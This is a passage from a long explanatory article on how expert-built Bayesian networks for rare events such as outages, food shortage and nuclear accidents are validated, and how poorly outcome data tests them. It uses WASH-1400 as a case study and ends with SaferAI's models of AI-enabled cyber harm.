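The teams also disagreed about consequences. For a ruptured ship's tank in calm weather, their estimates of how far a lethal concentration of ammonia would spread ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. They didn't know how much ammonia would evaporate after spilling onto water, and assumed anything from 8% to 60%. For the large refrigerated tank, they disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that only 40% of the roof would break. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk.

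A single team's error range would not have shown this spread. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which individual teams' ranges were significantly narrower than the range of best estimates across the teams. An organisation that commissions one network and asks its builders how uncertain they are may therefore be given a range that is far too narrow.

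### Adding real outcomes to the comparison

*Benchmark exercise on risk assessment methods*, by Carcassi, Hansen and colleagues, describes an exercise for a hydrogen refuelling station that existed only as a design in imaginary surroundings. Using a hypothetical station lets organisers give every team the same complete description and find gaps in knowledge, but the station will never have an accident record to settle disputes about it.

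Organisers can sometimes obtain outcomes for part of a problem. *Jack Rabbit III*, from the British atmospheric dispersion modelling committee ADMLC, describes an exercise in which 21 groups modelled releases of pressurised ammonia. Unlike the ASSURANCE teams, these groups could compare their results with measurements from ammonia field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. Such trials can show which models predict the spread of a cloud well, but not how often a tank will rupture.

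Nuclear researchers applied the same idea to human error. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* describes how they compared predictions with the performance of real crews in a control room simulator. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), thirteen teams received the same information and predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents.

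Almost every team used a different method, so a poor prediction could have come from the method or from the people applying it. In a follow-up study by the NRC at a US plant's simulator, several teams therefore used the same method. Organisers of a benchmark for Bayesian networks could also give several separate panels the same elicitation procedure. Differences between the resulting networks would show how much a network depends on who is on the panel.

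## What do extreme inputs and sensitivity tests reveal?

A modeller who has no second network for comparison can still run the first one and check whether it behaves sensibly. It is easier to say what should happen when an input reaches its limit than how likely an outage should be in an ordinary year, which few people know. Pitchforth and Mengersen explain the extreme-condition test with an airport network. If the modeller sets the number of passengers to zero, the network should give a probability of 1 that the airport processes zero passengers.

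A direct extreme-condition test covers a small part of the network, such as one node and its parents, while an indirect test covers the whole network. In both, the modeller should write down the expected answer before running the network, because people who have already seen a result can usually think of a reason for it. For the outage network, the list of expected answers might look like this:

| Test | Condition | Expected answer | Network's answer |
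|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | High or low capability | Attack more likely if high | 50% and 10% |
| Direct | Attack on weak or strong defences | Outage more likely if weak | 20% and 2% |
| Direct | No attack | No outage | 0% |
| Indirect | High capability, weak defences | Highest risk of the four combinations | 10% |
| Indirect | Low capability, strong defences | Lowest risk of the four combinations | 0.2% |

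The network passes all five tests, but only the test with no attack has an exact expected answer. For the other four, the modeller can predict only the order of the results. One reason is that the states are too broad to be true extremes. "Weak" covers both an organisation with outdated software and one with no defences at all, so nobody can say in advance that an attack on weak defences must succeed.

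Direct tests show which table is at fault, while indirect tests can reveal unexpected results that appear only when the tables are combined. Suppose the builders add an arrow from capability to defences because organisations invest more when they face capable attackers. They set the chance of strong defences at 0.95 if capability is high and 0.2 if it is low. Attacks are still more likely when capability is high, and outages are still more likely when defences are weak. But the whole network now gives a 1.5% yearly chance of an outage if capability is high and 1.6% if it is low. This could be true if organisations respond that strongly, but an expert who had written down that high capability would make outages more likely would have to reconsider either that expectation or the new figures.

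### Should the risk be zero without an attack?

The outage network has a leak probability of zero, as do some models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The leak probability is the probability that an event occurs when none of the causes in the network is present. Zero is correct only if the outage node means an outage caused by an attack. If it means any major outage, the leak probability should be above zero.

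Suppose software faults and operators' mistakes cause a major outage in 3% of years, whether or not an attack occurs. The overall yearly chance of an outage then rises from 2.0% to 5.0%. The risk is 3.9% when capability is low and 7.5% when it is high, so high capability roughly doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by five.

The leak matters even more when an analyst reasons backwards from an outage. An outage makes an attack certain in the original network, but only 53% likely with the 3% leak. If the service went down in a year without an attack, the original network could not update its probabilities, because it gives that combination a probability of zero and the software would have to divide by zero.

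The expected answer in an extreme-condition test can therefore be wrong. A reviewer who expected zero would pass the original network and fail the corrected one. The builders should either rename the node "outage caused by an attack" or ask someone who repairs failed services how often other causes lead to an outage.

### A tenfold error that passes

Suppose every outage probability in the original table is ten times too low. An attack causes an outage with probability 0.02 if defences are weak and 0.002 if they are strong. High capability with weak defences gives a 1% risk, low capability with strong defences gives 0.02%, and no attack still gives zero. The order is unchanged, so the network passes every test in the list, but it gives a yearly outage risk of 0.2% instead of 2%.

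Reasoning backwards from an outage does not expose the error either. The network still gives a 68% probability that capability was high and a 13% probability that defences were strong. Dividing all the outage probabilities by ten does not change these figures, because they depend on how likely an outage is under one condition relative to another.

To catch the error, a reviewer has to predict the size of the risks as well as their order. For example, a reviewer might predict that highly capable attackers should cause an outage at a weakly defended organisation in 5% to 20% of years. The original network's 10% would pass and the altered network's 1% would fail. But this test depends on the accuracy of the reviewer's range, which is hard to check because an organisation's own records would take a very long time to show whether the yearly risk is 2% or 0.2%.

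The next table compares the tenfold error with two other mistakes.

| Mistake | High capability, weak defences | Low capability, strong defences | Yearly chance of an outage | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.2% | 2.0% | |
| Outage figures for weak and strong defences swapped | 1% | 2% | 2.8% | Yes |
| Outage figures divided by ten | 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | No |
| Chance of high capability entered as 0.7 instead of 0.3 | 10% | 0.2% | 3.5% | No |

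The tests immediately reveal the mistake in the swapped figures. A reviewer who saw only the overall result would probably accept that result, because a yearly risk of 2.8% looks plausible.

Extreme-input tests miss the wrong probability of high capability because setting an input to a fixed state overrides its probability. A test that fixes both capability and defences uses neither the 0.3 nor the 0.6. It also cannot reveal a missing arrow from capability to defences, because that arrow affects how often their states occur together but not the outcome of each combination.

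### Directional tests and sensitivity analysis

In a directional test, the modeller changes one input, not necessarily to an extreme value, and predicts whether an output will rise, fall or stay the same. The input can also be an effect and the output one of its causes. The outage network fails one such test because its 68% probability that attackers are highly capable does not rise when an attack causes an outage.

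Sensitivity analysis also measures the size of each response. In *Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network*, Pollino, Woodberry and colleagues (2007) combined expert judgement with data to model native fish in Australia's Goulburn Catchment, and used two kinds of sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity to findings measures how much the output depends on what an analyst observes, and sensitivity to parameters measures how much it depends on the probabilities in the network's tables. Pitchforth and Mengersen use both to test validity by asking whether the real system would be sensitive to the same things.

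A common measure of sensitivity to findings is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable's value reduces uncertainty about another. In the outage network, learning whether an attack occurred reduces uncertainty about an outage by 0.045 bits, compared with 0.014 bits for defences and 0.009 bits for capability. The modeller can compare this ranking with one an expert wrote beforehand.

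If the expert had ranked capability above defences, the conflict with the network's ranking might have led the modeller to notice the missing arrow from capability to outages. Adding that arrow, with the probabilities used for it earlier, raises the figure for capability to 0.026 bits, above the figure for defences. The extreme-condition tests would not have revealed the missing arrow, because the network passes all five with or without it.

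To test sensitivity to parameters, the modeller changes one number at a time. Raising the chance that an attack on strong defences causes an outage from 0.02 to 0.03 adds 0.13 percentage points to the yearly risk. Raising the chance of an outage without an attack from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.78 points, because 78% of years have no attack. The output is therefore most sensitive to the chance of an outage without an attack, which the builders may have set to zero without discussing it with an expert.

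Neither analysis can rank a factor that is missing from the network. For example, the outage network has no node for software quality, which an engineer might consider the most important factor. The analyses also don't reveal the tenfold error, because dividing the outage probabilities by ten doesn't change the ranking of findings.

### The northern Ghana food network

In *Validation approaches of an expert-based Bayesian Belief Network in Northern Ghana*, Kleemann, Celio and Fürst (2017) tested a network that estimates whether people in a poor farming region will have enough food under different weather and land use. In the extreme-condition test, food provision fell under floods, droughts, land pressure and poverty, as expected. But the other checks showed high uncertainty about the structure and low reliability of the inputs.

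The test with floods and droughts also shows why directional predictions need care. More rain helps crops up to a point and then harms them, so a reviewer who expected more rain always to mean more food would have marked the network's correct result as an error.

Kleemann (2018) describes the network in detail in *An expert-based ecosystem services assessment under land use and land cover changes*. The network covers Ghana's Upper East Region, where most people live on what they grow in the rainy season. More than 90 experts contributed to it, and the modellers also used statistics, published research and crop simulations. The network gives a 75% probability that a rainy season's harvest will cover food demand in the following dry season, but only a 37% probability that there will be enough food in the next rainy season, before the new harvest.

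Besides the extreme-condition test, the researchers statistically compared probabilities from different expert groups and compared outputs with figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Ghana's agriculture ministry. They also checked nodes and arrows against the literature, and scientists and agricultural officers reviewed the structure.

An extreme-condition test could not reveal some of the weaknesses in the inputs. For example, the crop simulations assumed the best possible land management and left out pests and disease. If this made the simulated yields too high in all weather, a drought would still reduce them and the network would still pass. This is the same problem as the tenfold error in the outage network, though probably on a much smaller scale.

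The part of the network that models water had even less support. Four scientists with divergent opinions estimated how much rain runs off the land or reaches groundwater. One expert supplied the assumption that people can use at most 2% of the region's potential water. If people can use 1–2%, the network gives up to a 19% chance of scarcity in a dry season that follows a short rainy season with little rain. The chance is 29% if they can use only 0.5–1%. The researchers did not know which range was right, so they gave each a 50% probability. Scarcity is most likely when the rains are poor under both ranges, so checking that the network responds in the expected direction can't show which range is right.

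Sensitivity analysis shows that the amount of accessible water at the end of the rainy season depends most on the share that people can reach, which is one of the least certain inputs. That share has a mutual information of 0.32 bits with the amount of accessible water, compared with 0.10 bits for rainfall. Outside estimates provide little help, because eight field officers put the chance of water scarcity in the dry season anywhere from 10% to 60%. The network's figure of 15% falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

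Kleemann writes that sensitivity analysis identifies the nodes that need the most accurate estimates but does not validate a model. That is true of the calculation alone. However, in her discussion she also compares some of the network's responses with outside evidence, which does test the network.

The network gives farmers' income the largest effect on food supply, ahead of agricultural programmes, irrigation and erosion control, mainly because richer farmers can buy more fertiliser. But Kleemann cites a study of 530 farmers in northern Ghana in which village, education, age and gender explained fertiliser use better than wealth did. The study casts doubt on fertiliser purchases as the main reason for the effect, though higher incomes may still improve food supply.

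In the network, erosion control doesn't change the chance of having enough water. Kleemann warns that it may still do so in reality, because the network leaves out the sediment and chemicals that erosion carries into rivers. The network also treats water running off bare land as available to people, although some of it may cause floods instead. A directional test of whether clearing vegetation should improve the water supply would have drawn attention to this assumption.

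Kleemann and her co-authors conclude that the network can provide general trends but is unreliable for details of individual parts. This is a fair summary if "trends" means the direction of an effect. But the claim that raising incomes may do more for food security than agricultural programmes compares the sizes of two effects, and passing the extreme-condition test provides almost no support for it.

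### Seven predictions out of eleven

*Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* relies on directional tests for most of its validation. Its network has eight variables and 99 probabilities, and estimates whether people in India intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. The researchers had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate every probability from the point of view of each of 100 invented customers. For each probability, they discarded the highest and lowest 10% of the answers and averaged the rest. The survey took about two hours and cost about $6.

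The researchers then drew 100,000 simulated customers from the tables and used them to estimate the tables again. The paper acknowledges that this adds no information about real customers. The main check was therefore the eleven theory-based predictions. By the paper's count, seven held, three failed and one was inconclusive.

Seven out of eleven is a weaker result than it sounds, because if each prediction had a 50% chance of holding by luck, at least seven would hold 27% of the time. The predictions also overlap. For example, one is that intention to seek care is higher among confident customers, and another is that it is higher among customers who are both confident and health-conscious.

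Some predictions can pass or fail depending on whether the modeller selects simulated customers who already have a given input value or imposes that value on everyone. For example, one prediction is that people under strong social influence will have a lower intention. Among simulated customers who are already under strong influence, 43% have a high intention, below the average of 53%, so the prediction holds. If the modeller imposes strong influence on everyone, the figure is 61%, so the prediction fails. The results differ because people under strong influence tend to be less confident to begin with. The modeller needs to choose between the two calculations before seeing either result.

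The paper explains its failed predictions instead of counting them against the network, which weakens the test. An explanation can still be useful if it leads to a new prediction. The paper suggests that a favourable attitude raises intention only alongside confidence or social support. If so, attitude should make little difference to customers who have neither. But in the published tables, a favourable rather than unfavourable attitude raises the chance of a high intention from 8% to 50% for customers with low confidence, no social influence and moderate health consciousness.

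The original prediction holds in the published tables. Across all customers, the tables give a 90% chance of high intention when attitude is favourable and a 28% chance when it is unfavourable. They also reproduce the paper's overall figure for intention to within half a percentage point, so they appear to be the tables the researchers used.

Four other verdicts conflict with the tables. The paper rejects the predictions that attitude and confidence together raise intention and that barriers to Western medicine improve attitudes to Ayurveda, but both hold in the tables. It accepts the predictions that poor health improves attitudes to Ayurveda and that barriers to Ayurvedic care worsen them, but the tables show the reverse of both. Reading the two states of attitude in the wrong order would produce all five conflicting verdicts, so a labelling mistake is one possible cause.

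If the published tables are correct, eight predictions hold instead of seven, but the failures are different and harder to excuse. For example, the chance of a favourable attitude rises from 17% to 78% as barriers to Ayurvedic care rise from low to high. The researchers reviewed the tables by hand and found them plausible.

A direct extreme-condition test would have exposed the problem. Someone in poor health who faces few barriers to Ayurvedic care and many to Western medicine should be among the most favourable to Ayurveda. The published table gives this person a 17% chance of a favourable attitude, and gives someone in equally poor health with the barriers reversed a 64% chance.

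## Can predictions be tested when the outcome almost never occurs?

Two versions of the outage network differ by the tenfold error that passed every extreme-input test. One gives a 2% yearly chance of an outage and the other gives 0.2%. A single organisation's outage records are hardly enough to distinguish them.

Suppose an organisation has gone ten years without an outage. The probability of such a record is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, if the yearly chance of an outage is 2%, and 0.998¹⁰, or 98%, if it is 0.2%. The likelihood ratio, which is the larger probability divided by the smaller, measures how strongly the record favours one figure over the other, and here it is only 1.2 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would now give the 0.2% figure a 55% chance of being right.

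| Record | Probability if the risk is 2% | Probability if the risk is 0.2% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage in 10 years | 82% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 for 0.2% |
| No outage in 50 years | 36% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 for 0.2% |
| No outage in 165 years | 3.6% | 72% | 20 to 1 for 0.2% |
| One outage in 10 years | 17% | 2.0% | 8.5 to 1 for 2% |
| One outage in 50 years | 37% | 9.1% | 4.1 to 1 for 2% |

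One outage is much stronger evidence than one quiet year, but each quiet year offsets some of that evidence, and a single outage in about 127 years would favour neither version. The 8.5 to 1 ratio is also too high if the outage is the reason someone checked the network, because organisations that had ten quiet years would then never appear in the comparison.

These ratios compare only two figures. Ruling out every yearly risk above 0.2% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 years without an outage, since 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After *n* years without an outage, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk is about 3/*n*. All of these calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which no organisation's would for 165 years or more.

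The problem is worse for rarer events. Rae and colleagues consider a risk assessment that predicts one accident in a million years. They call a plant's accident-free lifetime of forty years "negligible evidence" that the prediction is correct. Forty years without an accident are only 1.004 times as likely if the prediction is correct as they are if the true risk is a hundred times higher.

### The Brier score and the tenfold error

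Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In a year without an outage, a forecast of 2% scores 0.02² = 0.0004 and a forecast of 0.2% scores 0.000004. The lower forecast therefore scores better in every such year, even if it is wrong.

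Over a long period, a forecast *p* for an event with a true probability *q* has an expected score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for error. If the true risk is 2%, the correct forecast has an expected score of 0.0196. A forecast of 0.2%, ten times too low, has an expected score of 0.0199, less than 2% worse. Its penalty is 0.000324, the same as for forecasting 51.8% when the true chance is 50%. A forecast of 20%, ten times too high, would have a penalty a hundred times as large.

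A good Brier score for a rare event is therefore weak evidence that the forecast has the right order of magnitude. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is more sensitive because it depends on the ratio between probabilities. By this measure, the forecast of 0.2% is about 29% worse than the correct one. But changing the score doesn't solve the shortage of data, because almost all of the difference appears in years with an outage, and an organisation with a 2% annual risk waits an average of fifty years for one.

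### Two meanings of predictive validity

Because outcomes are scarce, modellers sometimes use "predictive validity" to mean something easier to test. Pitchforth and Mengersen use the term for agreement between the network's behaviour and the real system's, but they also allow comparison with a hypothesised model, which experts might supply through case studies or formal walkthroughs.

The second kind of test can be much weaker, as the network that rates taxonomists' expertise shows. Caley and colleagues rated their seven invented taxonomists with four versions of the network, each using weights from a different senior taxonomist. As expected, the ratings rose from a doctoral student to the world's best taxonomist, and the four versions largely agreed.

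The invented scores determined much of this result, beyond guaranteeing that the world's best taxonomist came first. If all weights are positive, a taxonomist who scores at least as high as another on every input, and higher on some, must rank above them. This condition holds for nine of the 21 possible pairs among the seven taxonomists. The early-career researcher, for example, equals or beats the doctoral student on all eighteen inputs. In five more pairs, the stronger taxonomist scores lower on only one input, so the network could hardly have ranked most of the 21 pairs differently.

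The most informative case was a late-career taxonomist who had published widely but did poor-quality work. This person scored high on some inputs and low on others, so the result depended on how the inputs were weighted. The results of the four versions differed more for this taxonomist than for any other. Caley and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to do poor work and that the network does not distinguish between them well enough. They did not investigate further, but they propose testing a wider range of such profiles.

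A test on invented cases can find mistakes, and this one found a plausible weakness. But "behaviour test" would be a more accurate name for it than "predictive validity", because the expected answers came from the researchers' own beliefs about expertise, and no outside evidence could contradict them. The researchers wanted to weight taxonomists' estimates of how many species live on coral reefs, so they could conceivably have tested predictive validity by checking whether highly rated taxonomists give more accurate estimates for groups whose species are already well counted.

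Validation reports are also easier to read if "predictive validation" refers only to comparisons with real outcomes. A reader who learns that an outage network "passed predictive validation" will probably assume that someone compared its forecasts with actual outages.

### Scoring the events that happen often

Modellers can get closer to a real test by checking events that occur more often than the final outcome. In the outage network, attacks are eleven times as common as outages. Suppose one version of the network gives a 22% yearly chance of an attack and another gives 5%. Ten years without an attack would favour the second version by about 7 to 1, because the chance of such a run is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) under the second version and 8% (0.78¹⁰) under the first. Attacks in three of the ten years would instead favour the first version by about 21 to 1.

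Attack counts test the part of the network that leads to attacks, but not the last table. The two versions that differ by the tenfold error give the same chance of an attack, so attack counts can't distinguish them. To do that, the organisation must also record whether each attack caused an outage. An attack causes an outage with probability 9.2% in one version and 0.92% in the other, and it would take 34 attacks without an outage to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. At 0.22 attacks a year, that would take about 156 years, which is little better than 165.

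Nuclear engineers have long experience with this kind of check, because pumps and valves fail far more often than reactor cores melt. Their probabilistic risk assessments use component failure rates to estimate the probability of a serious accident. The NRC, which regulates American reactors, compared the failure rates in such assessments with operating records and found them generally consistent. It considers this unsurprising, because analysts derive the rates from operating records.

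The frequencies of events that can start an accident were a better test, because early analysts had taken them from expert judgement. These estimates were higher than the rates in later records. That error was on the cautious side, but it doesn't show that the assessments overstated the total risk. If experts overestimate how often accidents begin and underestimate how often safety systems then fail together, the total can still be too low. Rae and colleagues similarly object that the few direct comparisons of risk estimates with outcomes concern frequent events inside a system, so they don't show that the estimate for the whole system is accurate.

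### Near misses and precursors

A precursor is an event that goes part of the way towards the outcome. The outage network could include a node for whether attackers take control of a critical server. Suppose they do so in 46% of attacks, and an outage follows in 20% of those cases. The chance that an attack causes an outage is still 9.2%, but the organisation can now count server takeovers, which occur in about 10% of years.

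How much this helps depends on which step is wrong. If attackers actually take control in 4.6% of attacks, critical breaches occur in only 1% of years, and about 31 years without one would favour that lower rate by 20 to 1. But if the last step is wrong, and an outage follows only 2% of breaches, the organisation needs about 15 breaches without an outage to reach 20 to 1, which would again take about 150 years at one breach every ten years.

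Analysts can also use precursors to estimate the number of accidents, by assigning each precursor a probability that it would have caused one and adding up these probabilities. Ten breaches that each had a 20% chance of causing an outage would count as two outages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 NRC report that used precursors to study core damage, the serious overheating of a reactor's fuel. Its analysts screened 19,400 reports of events at American reactors, examined 529 in detail and identified 52 from 1969 to 1979 as significant.

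This method uses evidence that accident counts leave out. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) recommend using such statistics to complement risk models, which they consider weak at estimating the absolute level of overall risk. However, the evidence is only partly independent of a model. Although the breaches are observed, the 20% chance that a breach causes an outage is a judgement, and if that figure comes from the outage network, any error in it carries over into the estimate.

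### Withheld cases and pooled records

A modeller can withhold some past cases from the people who build the network, then compare its predictions for those cases with what happened. For the outage network, each case file would record the attackers' capability, the state of the defences and whether the service went down. The files must include failed attacks, because a network that gave every attack a high chance of success would do well if tested only on successful ones. Famous cases are poor tests because the experts will already know them.

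Withheld cases usually test how well the network ranks cases better than they test the size of the risk. Suppose the modeller finds twenty attacks that caused outages and selects twenty that did not. The network should give higher probabilities to the first group. But outages make up half the sample only because the modeller chose it that way, so that share cannot be used to judge whether the average probability should be 9.2% or 0.92%. The version with the tenfold error ranks all forty cases in the same order as the original, so it gets the same result.

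Pooling the records of many similar organisations tests the predicted size of the risk. If 1,000 organisations each have a 2% chance of an outage in a given year, about 20 will have one, compared with about two if the chance is 0.2%.

The calculation requires the organisations to be exchangeable, meaning that the forecast doesn't depend on which organisation is which. A 2% average could come from 900 organisations with a risk of 0.2% and 100 with a risk of 18.2%. The pooled record would then support the average, but 2% would be a very poor estimate of nearly every organisation's own risk. Outages also have to be reasonably independent. If all 1,000 organisations rely on one cloud provider, a year without an outage at that provider produces 1,000 outage-free records that together contain little more information than one.

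### Questions with known answers

When outcomes can't be observed, a modeller can test the experts instead. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the modeller asks experts "seed" questions from their own field whose answers the modeller knows or will soon learn. For a quantity such as the number of attacks reported in an industry last year, each expert typically estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis.

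These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *sᵢ* is the share that actually falls in range *i* and *pᵢ* is the share that should, the calibration score for *q* questions is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2q × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

If one of ten true answers falls in the lowest range, four in each of the two middle ranges and one in the highest, the score is about 0.83, so the answers fit the expert's stated uncertainty well. For a second expert, with three true answers in the lowest range, two and three in the middle ranges and two in the highest, the score is 0.014. This expert was far too confident, because half of the true answers fell outside the middle ranges, which should have contained 90% of them.

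An expert could avoid such surprises by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can give poorly calibrated experts no weight. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate, which is a strong reason to test a panel before relying on its probabilities. They also found that weighting experts by performance produced more accurate and more informative answers overall than weighting them equally.

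It is harder to establish whether the scores carry over to other questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison of 45 studies for judging the weights on the same seed questions, and by the same measure, that had been used to set them. Later researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. In a study of invasive carp in Lake Erie, performance weighting did somewhat worse on the withheld questions than on the original ones, but still better than equal weighting.

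Another difficulty is the small number of questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The questions may also overlap, so an expert who misjudges one industry trend gets several answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this overlap.

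Withholding seed questions shows that skill on some answerable questions carries over to others, but not that it extends to questions without available answers, which are the ones that matter in a rare-event network. An expert may know how many attacks to expect in an industry without knowing whether an attack on strong defences succeeds 2% or 0.2% of the time. Good seed scores therefore give modest support to the numbers an expert supplies, strongest where the seed questions most resemble the ones those numbers answer, but they do not test the network's arrows.

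### WASH-1400 and the nuclear record

Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare a model of unlikely disasters with decades of experience. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk of damage to a reactor's core. Like Bayesian networks, these trees build the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of more common ones, and modellers can redraw a fault tree as a Bayesian network.

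Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a contractor in the 1960s had earlier estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. Officials recognised that these figures were far too optimistic, largely because it was hard to estimate the chance that one cause would disable several systems at once. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of more than 50 people for three years on WASH-1400.

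According to the NRC, the study implied about one accident every 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), or 0.005 accidents a year for a fleet of 100 reactors. The study's summary for the NRC also put non-nuclear events at about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear power to kill large numbers of people.

According to Bartel, a review committee led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method and the study's account of how accidents develop in its 1978 report, but found that the study had understated its uncertainty and claimed far too much in its summary. The study had examined only two reactors, considered accidents only at full power, and dealt inadequately with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute risk figures.

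Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant escaped. Operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks as more important than most engineers believed, and had also given operator error a large role. Many specialists had been more worried about large pipe breaks, so the accident was good evidence for the study's account of causes. According to an NRC history, the accident "saved a report".

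The accident was much less favourable to the study's overall frequency. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* notes that American commercial reactors had operated for only about 400 reactor-years. At one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was 2%. The accident favoured a rate ten times higher by about 8 to 1, almost the same ratio as for one outage in ten years. The evaluation nevertheless found the accident consistent with WASH-1400. It compared the accident with the study's estimate for a similar release of radioactivity instead of the total for core damage, so the verdict depends on which event the analyst counts.

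Later experience in the United States weakened the case against WASH-1400's figure. The NRC counts one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of at least one such accident in that time was 17%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a rate ten times higher has fallen from about 8 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. The NRC's statistical range for American plants, from one accident in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250, includes WASH-1400's figure but is wide enough to include many others.

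Worldwide records contain more accidents, but there is more disagreement about what to count. The table gives several counts, some collected by the NRC and others made by Raju (2014) in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* from records up to the end of 2012.

| What the analyst counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with two particular containment designs | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
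| All reactors ever connected to a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with the three Fukushima reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Accidents at the highest level of the international scale | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| American reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

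Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each damaged reactor also contributes its own years of operation to the total. But one tsunami caused all three, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often such a disaster begins. A count made just before the tsunami would have included five accidents instead of eight.

Raju uses the record to challenge reactor vendors' risk figures, which were much lower than WASH-1400's. For example, the operator of the Kudankulam plant in India gave a core-damage frequency of one in ten million reactor-years (10⁻⁷). Even on assumptions that favour the industry, Raju calculates a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is that low. This calculation assumes that every reactor has the same constant risk, but Raju reports that the vendors' figures remain implausible even after allowing for large improvements over time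 or differences between regions.

The NRC rejects this kind of comparison as a basis for regulation. Reactors are not exchangeable, because they differ in design, operation and surroundings, and owners have changed them in response to past accidents and risk assessments. An average over Chernobyl, Fukushima and a modern American plant may not describe any of them. Assessments for 61 American units give frequencies from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

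This objection is a good reason to doubt that the next reactor's risk is one in 1,900. It is a weaker defence of one in ten million, which would require the new design to be about 5,000 times safer than the average reactor in Raju's record. A vendor may have good engineering reasons to expect some improvement, but experience can't confirm one that large. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most one in ten million would take about 30 million reactor-years without an accident.

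Raju's account of Fukushima shows how a calculated probability can be far too low. The site had thirteen backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly twelve failing would be about 10⁻¹¹. The tsunami disabled twelve at once. Checking the 10% against maintenance records would have supported that figure without exposing the false assumption of independence.

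The physicist Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee, later judged that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The record supports only part of this judgment. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, after the draft had appeared, provided an unplanned test on a case the draft had not used. The final report gave the fire's implications only a cursory analysis, and analysts had to develop detailed fire models afterwards. A French study later showed that the risk during low-power operation and shutdown, which WASH-1400 had left out, could be comparable to the risk at full power under some conditions.

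The NRC has since estimated about 0.005 core-damage accidents a year for the whole American fleet, the same total that WASH-1400 gave for 100 reactors. The NRC calls the similarity largely coincidental. The modern total includes earthquakes, fires and floods, for which WASH-1400 provided no figures, and the plants have changed. Studies in the mid-1990s had put the total at about 0.01. The estimate fell partly because analysts improved their models and partly because owners improved their plants, sometimes by fixing weaknesses that the risk assessments had found.

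## How have networks that estimate AI-enabled cyber harm been validated?

WASH-1400 estimated the risk of accidents that had hardly ever happened. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to do something similar for cyberattacks by people who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models that SaferAI built as Bayesian networks and released in December 2025. Each model estimates the yearly damage, in dollars, from one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists, who send emails that trick people into giving away money or access, to espionage by the most capable states. Two cover ransomware attacks, one on small companies and one on large ones.

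### From a benchmark score to a damage figure

Every model multiplies four risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $253 million.

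The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of success at each step of an attack, because the models assume that the attacker must succeed at every step. With the steps counted separately, the model of ransomware against small companies has ten factors. If each factor were 26% too high, the damage figure would be ten times too high, although few reviewers would object to a 26% error in any one factor.

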